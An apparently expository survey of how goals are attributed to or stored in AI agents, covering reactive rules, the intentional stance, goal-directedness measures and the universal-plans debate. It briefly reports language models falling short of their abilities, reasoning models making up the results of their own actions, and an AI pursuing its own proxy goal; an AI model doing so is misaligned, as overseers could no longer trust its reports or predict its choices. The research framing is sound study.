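The bar-grabbing list has one fixed goal, whereas Nilsson's *goto(loc)* takes its target as a parameter. *goto(loc)* therefore falls between the view that goals are stored data and the view that well-arranged rules are enough. The order of its rules encodes the steps, as in the bar-grabbing list, but its target is data that the rules use, as in the sugar factory model.

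His program for getting around obstacles, *amble(loc)*, even produces subgoals, because it calls itself with a point beside the obstacle as the new target. The robot keeps checking the original path while it heads for that point. If the obstacle moves away, the robot immediately drives straight to *loc* instead.

Kaelbling also lets a Gapps robot take orders by giving it the fixed goal of following them, with rules that test what kind of order it has received. An order to move reduces to going to the destination it names, and an order to stop reduces to stopping. This works only for kinds of order that the programmer has anticipated, because each kind needs its own test.

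Kaelbling and Rosenschein offer a general argument that such changing goals are a convenience. A designer may find it easier to describe the agent's choice of action as a function f′(g, i) of its current goal g and its information i. But the current goal must itself come from somewhere, and the only sources are the agent's information and its fixed goals, g₀. If a function *extract* works out the current goal from these, then

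f(i) = f′(extract(i, g₀), i)

so some function f of the information alone produces exactly the same behaviour. For any agent with changing goals, there is an equivalent description that doesn't mention them.

The equation is correct, but leaving the goal out of the description doesn't necessarily remove it from the agent. If someone tells the robot to go to room 5 and then leaves, the robot has to remember the order until it gets there. The equation counts the remembered order as part of the information i, but the order is still an explicit goal. The case for agents without stored goals is therefore strongest when the end never changes, or when the agent can look it up in its surroundings, as Blockhead does.

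Kaelbling and Rosenschein also describe an alternative to the compiler, an interpreter that applies goal-reduction rules while the robot is running. On each cycle, it starts from the top-level goal, tests the conditions as it meets them, and works down to a set of acceptable actions. Given the same goal and rules, both systems would normally allow the same actions in any situation, even though the interpreted robot would contain the goal and the compiled one would contain only conditions and actions.

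## Goals attributed from outside the mechanism

Some researchers hold that Kaelbling and Rosenschein's compiled and interpreted robots have the same goal in the same sense, although only the interpreted one stores it. These researchers think a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it is the best way to explain and predict what it does, regardless of how it stores its know-how.

### The knowledge level

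Allen Newell gave a version of this view in *The Knowledge Level* (1980), his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. He starts from the fact that engineers describe the same computer at several levels. A circuit has voltages, a logic diagram has bits, and a program has symbols, such as rules and the contents of working memory. Each level has its own laws, so a programmer can predict what a program will do without knowing anything about voltages.

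Newell proposed another level above the symbols, where the system is an agent with a body, some knowledge and some goals. One law, the principle of rationality, governs the agent's behaviour. If an agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. Newell defines knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to the agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle. For example, an observer with no theory of a friend's brain can predict what she will do by assuming her goals, looking at the surroundings they share and working out what would achieve those goals.

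The principle often fails to settle what an agent will do. If several actions lead to a goal, it allows all of them. If the agent has two goals, Newell adds a rule that it selects the actions that serve both, but there may be none, as when the hammer is to the west of Kaelbling's robot and the saw is to the east. Newell's example is a short story by Frank Stockton in which a princess signals to her lover which of two doors to open, knowing that one hides a tiger and the other a beautiful woman he would have to marry. The reader could not work out which door she chose even from a complete account of what she knows and wants.

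Newell calls this "radical incompleteness" and accepts that only the symbol level can explain some kinds of behaviour. Forgetting is one of them, since an agent described at the knowledge level never loses knowledge. The principle of rationality therefore cannot explain why people resume a puzzle more slowly after a longer interruption.

Newell considered goals to be internal to the agent, though an observer can infer them from behaviour. He insisted that computer levels are real features of the world, and that an agent acts as if it had certain knowledge because it contains a symbol system that lets it do so. An attributed goal can therefore be wrong even if it has correctly predicted the agent's behaviour so far.

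### The intentional stance and the early queen

The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed a similar idea with less emphasis on what is inside the agent. Taking his intentional stance means interpreting a thing's behaviour by "treating it as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires (quoted in Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018, *Agents and Devices*). The alternatives are the physical stance, which predicts behaviour from the laws of physics, and the design stance, which predicts it from what a thing is built to do.

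The intentional stance is unhelpful for a falling stone. An observer could say that the stone wants to reach the ground, but would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which physics predicts directly. Dennett regarded the thermostat as the simplest artefact to which the stance applies. Orseau and colleagues explain that "if the temperature is too low, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of a thermostat. For a strong Go program, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its internal settings.

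Dennett's chess example comes from his review of *The Language of Thought*, a 1975 book in which the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that thinking consists of operations on mental symbols. A programmer had told Dennett that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program had many kinds of explicit representation, but none meant anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency emerged from the program's other calculations.

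Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that the example did not count against his view, which he summarized in the slogan "no intentional causation without explicit representation". Whether the program represents the rule about the queen depends on whether it consults the rule as a step in its operation. Dennett's program does not, so no thought about bringing out the queen causes any of its moves. The program does have to represent the positions it works on.

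To compare the two views, suppose the program scores each board position by counting the squares its pieces could move to. A queen in the open can reach many squares, so the program tends to bring it out early, as Dennett's attribution predicts. But if the opponent has placed pieces so that an early queen would have little room, the program will probably keep it at home. In those games the attribution is misleading, and an observer who thinks the program wants mobile pieces will make better predictions than one who thinks it wants its queen out.

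Fodor's distinction matters more to someone who wants to change the program. If the rules read a stored instruction to bring out the queen, deleting that instruction ends the habit. In the program that counts squares, the programmer has to change the scoring, which also affects the other pieces.

Fodor's criterion is of little use when a system reliably reaches an end without representing it. Nilsson's bar-grabbing robot starts again whenever someone drags the bar away, and an onlooker can predict this by assuming that the robot wants the bar. Fodor could answer that the goal belonged to Nilsson, who put the rules in order. That answer is convincing for Nilsson's robot but less so for a system that learned its rules, because no designer worked out what each rule was for.

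One difficulty with Dennett's approach is that different combinations of goals and beliefs can explain the same behaviour. The program's moves are consistent with wanting to win and mistakenly believing that an early queen will help, but also with not caring about winning and simply wanting its queen out. The moves alone don't settle which explanation is right. Someone taking the intentional stance would choose the mistaken belief, because they start by assuming that the player is rational and that a rational player wants to win.

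### Comparing a goal with a set of reactions

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They define a device as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which could be a set of condition-action rules. They describe an agent by the function it optimises. If the observer starts with even odds, the probability that a system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

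M_g is the average probability of the observed behaviour over all the goals the observer considers, and M_d is its average probability over all the devices.

A system moves around a simulated grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the next cell. An agent takes the shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from some mistakes.

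Suppose the system moves right eight times along a corridor that leads to the red balloon, and the next cell is always empty. The observer doesn't know how a device would react to an empty cell after a move to the right, so the first move has a probability of 1/4. As the same reaction recurs, the probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, and so on. Multiplying all eight probabilities gives M_d = 1/165. For M_g, the observer considers each balloon equally likely and doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes. If only one move is best at each step, the formula gives M_g as about 1/4 × 1/9 = 1/36. The probability that the system is an agent is then 165/(165 + 36), or 82 percent.

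Suppose that the corridor bends upward, and the system turns the corner and takes one more step. If the system is a device, each move is a reaction to a situation the observer has not seen before and needs its own explanation, so M_d falls by a factor of 16, to 1/2,640. M_g falls only to 1/44, because the goal of reaching the red balloon explains both moves. The probability that the system is an agent rises to 98 percent.

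When Orseau and colleagues had the system go straight to a balloon, the odds that it was an agent rather than a device were more than 900 to 1. They also classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, but as a device when it ran in circles or when it turned at each wall.

In another test, the system headed for the magenta balloon and then turned away to the green one. The agent hypothesis was much more probable if the observer allowed for agents that change their goals, but the device hypothesis explained the path better if every agent had to keep a single goal. The result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective.

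MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour instead of asking whether a system is an agent. They represent the goal as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For each level of success at achieving the goal, they find the most random way of acting that would reach that level. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it pursues it. They then pick the level that best predicts the observed actions and compare it with blind guessing. For a single decision,

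goal-directedness = average of ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 / number of possible actions)

In their example, a block of cheese is to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best prediction is that the mouse will approach the cheese with a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Giving left and right equal probability yields ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always approaches the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

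The predictions have the same mathematical form as ACT-R's choice among rules. But ACT-R stores its utilities, whereas here the observer supplies them, and the mouse might not contain any.

### Separating effort from ability

A system can fail to achieve a goal because it is not trying or because it is not able to. The mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time might have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as

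GD = (actual score − random score) / (score at full ability − random score)

A model that uses all of its relevant abilities scores 1, even if those abilities are too weak to complete the task perfectly. A model that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of about 10 percent. Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could achieve as follows:

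1. They gave the model the separate task of estimating the height of one block, and recorded its errors.
2. They simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.
3. They compared the simulated towers with the model's own towers and with towers of two randomly chosen blocks.

Suppose random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builder's average 18 and the model's average 16.5. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.5.

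Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025 and found that most did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results but left them well below what its abilities allowed.

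The goal-directedness scores differed from ordinary task performance. No model performed perfectly when asked to plan and build two towers of similar height, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the performance predicted from their separate abilities. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building when that was all it had to do, but it did no better than other models on the full task, so its goal-directedness was lower. The models ranked similarly across four tasks, which is some evidence that the measure captures a stable property. Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because those models often made up the results of their own actions. Since the models they did test are now old, the method is more informative than the particular scores.

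A low score also has more than one possible explanation. A model might understand each part of a task but not how the parts fit together, though the models' written reasoning suggests that this was rare. It might also be pursuing another goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The test measures how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, so a low score doesn't show that the model has no goal.

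### Many goals for one set of actions

The measures so far assume that the system's actions more or less serve its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. A policy specifies an action for every situation, much like a complete set of condition-action rules. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and mistakes.

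For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy, because a planner can produce that policy whatever the reward function is.

For example, suppose that a robot's battery is either low or full, and the robot can either charge or work. Charging fills the battery, and working drains it. Working on a low battery accomplishes nothing. An observer finds that the robot always charges when the battery is low and works when it is full. At least five combinations of goal and planner produce exactly this policy:

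| What the robot wants | Reward for charging when low | Reward for working when low | Reward for charging when full | Reward for working when full | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To get work done | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest total reward over time |
| To follow its rules | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Highest immediate reward |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and applies its rules |
| To break its rules | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest immediate reward |
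| To avoid work | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Lowest total reward over time |

If the robot's goal is to get work done, it charges its battery so that it can work. If its goal is to follow its rules, it gets a reward for each action the rules prescribe. If its goal is to avoid work, it plans so badly that it always does the opposite of what it should. Watching the robot for longer would not help an observer tell which goal it has, since the observer already knows what it does in both situations.

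Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer could choose among these descriptions by simplicity, which they measure by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both the goal and the planner. Any such program also specifies the policy, since running the planner on the goal produces it. Given the policy, a few more instructions are enough to specify contrived descriptions such as "reward whatever the policy does" or "ignore rewards and follow the policy", so these are always among the shortest. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes only a few more instructions, so simplicity cannot distinguish wanting to work from wanting to avoid it.

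They also argue that a reasonable description of a person would be much longer, because it would have to specify many biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and it applies less well to a machine with a short goal and an efficient planner.

Orseau and colleagues encountered a related problem. If the observer considers every possible computer program, they can describe a device as a program that works out what an agent with a certain goal would do. The device description is then at most a fixed amount longer than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the program's running time, so that the comparison includes the computation a device needs to get the results of planning.

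Newell anticipated the trick of rewarding whatever the agent does. In a footnote, he grants that one can always give an agent a set of preferences that specifies every choice directly, but says this "actually abandons the enterprise". The point of attributing a goal is to connect actions with what the agent knows about its surroundings, and a list of approved actions doesn't do that. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the trick by measuring goals over outcomes, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. They note that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score if its own actions count as outcomes.

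Neither reply rules out the reversed goals. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as one that always approaches it. They suggest one could make the score negative when the system does worse than chance. That would be sensible, but it assumes that systems tend to achieve their goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need some assumption of this kind, which they call a normative assumption, and cannot derive it from behaviour alone. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share such assumptions. Dennett's assumption of rationality is one, and Newell's principle is another. A defender of the intentional stance can accept the theorem, because the stance assumes that an agent is rational and does not infer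 this from behaviour. But an attributed goal is only as reliable as the assumption, which is weakest for systems that make systematic mistakes.

The theorem also applies only to what an observer can infer from behaviour. An engineer who looks inside STRIPS finds the goal stored separately from the planning procedure, and can tell that failure is not the program's goal.

### Which goal, exactly?

Even if an agent is rational, its goal can be hard to specify. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a grid wants a particular piece of cheese or any piece, and whether it wants to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Perhaps it only wants to stop being hungry. An observer can add conditions to a goal indefinitely, and the mouse's behaviour will fit many of these versions equally well.

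One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments illustrates the problem. They calculated the best policies for reaching a goal region of one to four squares in a small grid world. As the region grew, the policies scored lower for the goal of reaching it, because more ways of acting would succeed, which made success weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when they let a neural network search for the goal that best predicted the actions. The policies headed for the nearest squares in the region and so appeared to aim only at those, which made the goal that best predicted their behaviour narrower than the one used to calculate them.

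They also prove that if the mouse's movements affect its hunger only through the cheese, the mouse must score at least as high for some goal concerning the cheese as for any goal concerning hunger. An observer can therefore find evidence of a distant goal in what the agent does today, but can't use the measure to tell whether the agent wants the nearer thing for itself or only as a means to the distant one.

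A more recent experiment shows the same difficulty in a language model. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. In one version, a key opened a door that blocked the way, and the model collected the key every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves took it closer to the key.

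An observer could say that the model partly wants keys. It might instead believe that keys are usually needed in such puzzles, or have learned to move toward keys without any belief about what they are for. The counts don't distinguish these explanations, so Arghal and colleagues combined the behavioural tests with probes of the model's internal activity.

Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They argue that, on Dennett's view, several attributions can be equally valid if each makes successful predictions in its own context. A score then describes how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not a property of the system alone.

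Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's supporting cases are weaker than others. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, a stone that can't move, and a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In each case, random behaviour does as well as any other. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, which seems right for the stone and the missing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that every possible behaviour would then get the same score, so a 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues already say that a lack of evidence for a goal need not mean the goal is absent.

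In another case, two mice compete for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. The diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues use describe a single agent whose surroundings don't respond strategically. Methods exist for several agents, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity that is hard to calculate can still be objective.

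Their strongest argument is about granularity, but an observer can narrow the possibilities by changing the situation. If someone replaces the cheese with an identical piece and the mouse still goes for it, the mouse's goal wasn't specifically the original piece. No finite number of such tests settles every detail, but practical questions seldom require that. Two observers who agree on the possible goals and which outcomes to count will get the same score from the same behaviour, so the score depends on those choices but isn't a matter of taste.

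Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if researchers state the assumptions behind them and apply them only where they fit. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of several agents, without first defining each agent's goal. They concede that the simulations would become less relevant as people found new uses for AI systems.

### Predicting what an agent will do next

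The main practical reason for attributing a goal is to predict behaviour in situations the observer has not seen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that such predictions can fail even if the observer knows the agent's goal and the agent pursues it perfectly, because the observer may not know what the agent believes.

In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1, and its goal is for as many patients as possible to do well. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, A or B. The AI has learned exactly what happens under each treatment. The patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. Types 1 and 4 have level A, and the others have level B. Treatment 1 works for types 1, 2 and 4, and treatment 0 works for types 3 and 4, so the AI normally chooses treatment 1.

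Now suppose that a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at level A. Types 2, 3 and 5 have never had level A before, so the AI's past experience doesn't show how they would respond. Two different sets of beliefs fit everything the AI has observed:

| Patient type | Beliefs X: treatment 0 works | Beliefs X: treatment 1 works | Beliefs Y: treatment 0 works | Beliefs Y: treatment 1 works |
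|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2, on the drug | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3, on the drug | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5, on the drug | No | Yes | Yes | No |

With beliefs X, the AI expects treatment 1 to work for four types out of five and treatment 0 for one, so it chooses treatment 1. With beliefs Y, it expects treatment 0 to work for four and treatment 1 for two, so it chooses treatment 0. An observer who has seen all of the AI's past decisions and their results can't tell which beliefs it has.

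Bellot and colleagues also calculate when an observer can rule out a choice. In the simplest case, where the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can be sure that the AI will not choose treatment 0 if

P₁(A and success) > P₀(A and success) + P(B)

P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under treatments 1 and 0. The left side assumes that treatment 1 fails for every patient whose response to level A is unknown, and the right side assumes that treatment 0 succeeds for all of them. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out treatment 0. If only a tenth of patients had level B, and the two observed probabilities were 0.7 and 0.2, the left side would be 0.7 and the right side 0.3, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

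Behaviour therefore supports predictions about new conditions when those conditions were already common. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing. The limits are stricter if the observer isn't sure of the goal. If the AI has come to pursue its own measure of health instead of the intended one, the observer can't predict its choices in new conditions at all without some assumption about how closely the two measures are related.

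If the AI has learned the effects of its treatments under several different conditions, fewer sets of beliefs fit its experience, and the observer can rule out more choices. Amin and Singh showed earlier that an observer can identify the goal of an agent that acts optimally by watching it in enough different environments, apart from differences of scale that don't affect its choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies if the observer doesn't know how rational the agent is.

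Some researchers define an agent partly by how it responds to change. According to *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), *Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2023) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. Suppose an engineer reverses the wiring of a robot's motors, so the command to move forward drives it backward. If the engineer also corrects the description of that command, a robot with a planner will choose the opposite command. The lamp-following robot has nowhere to record the correction, so it will back away from its charger whenever it faces the lamp. Kaelbling's compiled robot would make the same mistake until someone reran the compiler with the corrected description.

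An observer could thus distinguish robots that had looked identical, without examining their mechanisms. But one such test isn't conclusive, because a designer who expected the motors to be reversed could have given the lamp-following robot a switch and a second set of rules for that case. The test is more informative when no designer prepared for the change.

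## What a stored goal adds to a set of rules

A designer can prepare rules for any particular change, such as reversed motors, and in one sense enough rules could always replace a stored goal. *Integrating planning and reactive control* makes the general argument by treating a controller as a machine that turns a stream of sensor readings into a stream of commands. It divides the machine into a planner and an execution module, so the plan is a set of bits that passes from the planner to the execution module and affects what the module does. An engineer can describe the whole machine as a mapping from situations to actions, or consider the two parts separately and say that the machine makes plans and follows them. The paper concludes that the distinction between planned and reactive behaviour is "largely in the eye of the beholder".

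A robot that plans its way past a box to its charger behaves exactly like a robot with three rules: in the hall, go to the doorway; at a blocked doorway, push the box; at a clear doorway, enter the alcove. This comparison holds for the situations the rules cover, but it doesn't account for how many rules it would take to cover more situations, or what happens to the rules when the goal changes.

### Two ways to play noughts and crosses

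Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One has a table that lists a move for every position. The other uses a search method called minimax:

1. Try every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until each line of play ends.
2. Score each finished game, for example as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Work backward from these scores, assuming that each player always picks the move that is best for them.
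4. Play the move with the highest resulting score.

If the table contains the moves that minimax would choose, the two programs play identically. The table isn't very large. It covers at most 3⁹ = 19,683 positions, because each of the nine squares is empty or holds a nought or a cross.

Suppose the rules change so that three in a row loses. With only a new test in step 2, the search program will play the new game perfectly. The table still lists the moves that complete a row, so Shah expects it to lose to any halfway competent opponent.

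A programmer could add a second table for the reversed game, but would have to fill it in beforehand. If the aim then changed to occupying all four corners, the program would need a third table, whereas minimax would again need only a new test.

The search program's flexibility depends on the stored winning condition, the stored legal moves and a procedure for working out where those moves lead. Adding the words "get three in a row" to the table would have no effect, because no process would read them. In the comments on Shah's post, a reader suggested that goal-directed behaviour may have gone into creating the table. Shah agreed that some goal picks out the moves in the table, but said it need not be inside the program. Similarly, Gapps compiles rules from a declared goal, but that goal need not be inside the program that runs them.

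### The cost of a table

Suppose a robot can move north, south, east or west on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. A table for reaching one target needs an entry for each of the 100 squares. A table for reaching any target needs an entry for each combination of square and target, or 10,000 entries. A robot that plans can instead store the current target and where each of the four moves leads from each square, which takes 400 entries plus the target.

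The table is therefore smaller if the target never changes. It is also faster, since the robot looks up one entry per move, while a planner might examine most of the 400 transitions before the robot moves. The planner is better when the target varies or the grid changes. A new wall between two neighbouring squares makes only two transitions wrong, one in each direction, but it could affect the large table's entries for many targets.

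On an open grid, the robot can instead store the target's coordinates and use five rules: if the target is further east, move east; if it is further west, move west; likewise for north and south; otherwise, stop. These rules replace all 10,000 entries without a map or a search, much as Nilsson's *goto* program does. They work because the same comparison gives a good move everywhere on the grid. If there are walls, the designer must add rules for them or give the robot a map.

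Other tasks have far more situations. A robot that has to track whether each of 20 doors is open faces 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible situations, even with a single goal. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number.

### The dispute over universal plans

These numbers were central to a dispute about universal plans, which specify an action for every possible situation. Schoppers (1987) proposed in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* that a planner could build such a plan in advance from descriptions of the available operators. The robot would then need no new plan when something unexpected happened, because the behaviour of its surroundings would determine which part of the plan it carried out.

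Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, objected that most universal plans are too large to store. His argument compares the number of possible plans with the number of circuits that could implement them. Suppose that a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors, that any combination of readings can occur, and that the robot only has to decide whether to act. Each of the 2ⁿ situations can have either answer, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ plans. A circuit of *g* gates can take at most

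16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

forms, because there are 16 types of gate with two inputs, and each connection can start at any gate or sensor. With 20 sensors, there are fewer circuits than plans until *g* reaches about 31,000. Each additional sensor nearly doubles that number, so most plans for a robot with 100 sensors would need an impossibly large circuit.

Ginsberg gave the example of stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but he assumed special sensors that indicate how much of the word is complete and which block to move first. Ginsberg found it unsurprising that a plan was possible with such sensors.

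Ginsberg also doubted that designers could foresee every sensible response. Schoppers had described a baby who wanders around knocking blocks over. Ginsberg imagined that the baby moved the first block each time he put it down to get the second. He might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom, and the right choice could depend on whose baby it was. But he didn't object to preparing for likely events, and he thought incomplete sets of reactions were reasonable for tasks such as playing a video game.

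Chapman replied that the counting argument applies to arbitrary functions, and real tasks are not arbitrary. The counting argument would also imply that computer vision is impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image's pixels would need an exponentially large circuit too. As a counterexample to the fruitcake argument, he had his program Blockhead copy a stack in a world of 45 blocks. The blocks have about 10⁵⁶ possible arrangements, and Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with 152 gates. It can ignore most differences between arrangements, such as which blocks are on top of the one it needs.

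This is a strong reply to the claim that the number of rules must grow with the number of situations. However, Blockhead's visual system handles part of the task, since it can find a block with a given label in one operation. Chapman argued that most of the system's operations are general and also found in human vision, but conceded that recognising letters is an exception. Blockhead also doesn't have to store a goal, because it has the model stack.

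Schoppers defended universal plans by arguing that one rule can cover a whole class of situations. In *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989), he described the plans as a way to save time by using more storage. A world of *N* blocks has roughly N^N states, but in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), the size of his universal plans grew only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, N^N is about 387 million and N³ is 729. The plans grow more slowly because their rules contain variables, so a rule such as "if block *x* has to move and block *y* is on top of it, move *y* to the table" applies to any pair of blocks.

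*Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) distinguishes plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg objected to the first kind, so the remaining disagreement was about how often an agent would meet a situation that its stored reactions didn't cover.

Jonsson and Backstrom (1996), in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, proved a more general limit. For some families of planning problems, no universal plan, even one with variables, can be small, choose each action quickly, and always reach its goal when the goal is reachable, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. In their proof, the starting situation encodes a logical formula, and the goal is reachable only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A plan with all three properties would therefore give a fast method for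 solving every formula of a given size.

The limit disappears if the plan is allowed to be large or slow. A complete table can be fast if its entries form a tree of yes-or-no questions, but it may be enormous. A planner that finds a shortest plan, outputs the first step and then starts again can be small, but it may take a very long time. Jonsson and Backstrom also count this planner as a universal plan, since it assigns an action to every situation. It has to find a shortest plan each time, because otherwise it might keep taking and undoing the same step forever.

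The proof keeps the goal fixed while the starting situation varies, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many goals. The space saving comes from reasoning at run time, and a stored goal is useful partly because that reasoning needs a test of success. Blockhead's 152 gates are consistent with the proof, because copying a stack is easy for an agent with no limit on moves. According to Jonsson and Backstrom, Selman showed in 1994 that a similar limit applies even to stacking blocks if the plan must use the fewest moves.

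### Telling the goal from the plan

A stored goal can also be useful when the agent has plenty of rules. Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002), in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, considered agents built on the belief-desire-intention model, or BDI. In most BDI programming systems of the time, a goal was only an event that triggered a plan, with no description of what the plan was meant to achieve. Winikoff and colleagues proposed the construct

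Goal(s, P, f)

where *s* is the condition to achieve, *P* is a set of plans and *f* is a condition under which the agent should give up. It works as follows:

1. If *s* is already true, succeed without doing anything. If *f* is true, fail.
2. Otherwise, choose a plan from *P* that suits the situation and start carrying it out.
3. If *s* or *f* becomes true along the way, abandon the plan and report success or failure.
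4. If the plan ends and neither is true, return to step 2, whether or not the plan went as intended.

Their example is a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. The construct makes a difference in several cases:

| Event | If the cat tracks only its plan | If the cat also stores its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the chair after the first jump | The plan has failed, so it stops | It looks for another route |
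| It finds food on a shelf on the way | It continues to the table | It eats the food on the shelf |
| It reaches the table, but the food has moved | The plan has succeeded, so it stops | It looks for the food |
| Someone removes all the food | It continues to the table | It gives up |

Nilsson's bar-grabbing robot would handle events like the first three, because it keeps testing whether it is holding the bar. But its list has no equivalent of *f*, so if someone took the bar away permanently, the robot would keep rotating. A designer could add a rule for that case, and Winikoff and colleagues acknowledge that existing BDI systems can already produce the same behaviour as their construct by other means. Their case for storing goals therefore relies more on an agent's ability to draw conclusions by comparing its goals.

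Suppose the cat wants to eat and to scratch the table, and there is food on both the table and the shelf. It can achieve both goals together only if it chooses the food on the table. To find such conflicts, the agent lists each goal's necessary subgoals, which appear in every plan for achieving it, and its possible subgoals, which appear in at least one. Two goals are certain to be compatible if none of their possible subgoals conflict, and certain to be incompatible if any of their necessary subgoals do. Otherwise, the agent has to choose its plans carefully.

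The agent also has to check whether it has enough resources for a new goal, by adding up the requirements of the whole existing goal. Suppose that 50 units of energy are available, a new goal needs 20, and an existing goal has two subgoals that need 25 each. The new goal is compatible with either subgoal alone, since 20 + 25 = 45, but all three together need 70.

The same comparison can show that work towards one goal also helps achieve another. Driving to the beach and driving to the garage may both require buying petrol, so one stop could serve both. A circuit compiled by Gapps can't make this comparison because it no longer contains the goals.

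The construct doesn't create new plans, because the programmer still supplies *P*. Later systems added planning to it. *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes* (de Silva, 2017) describes CANPlan, an agent language that keeps the construct and lets a programmer mark points where the agent must look ahead before acting. Looking ahead is useful when an irreversible action could leave the agent with no way to succeed.

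### Combining goals and combining behaviours

An agent can also combine stored goals into new ones, as Abel and Ho (2026) describe in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. Someone who wants to run a marathon and also wants to avoid injury can form the goal of running a marathon without getting injured. They will still train, but increase the distance more gradually.

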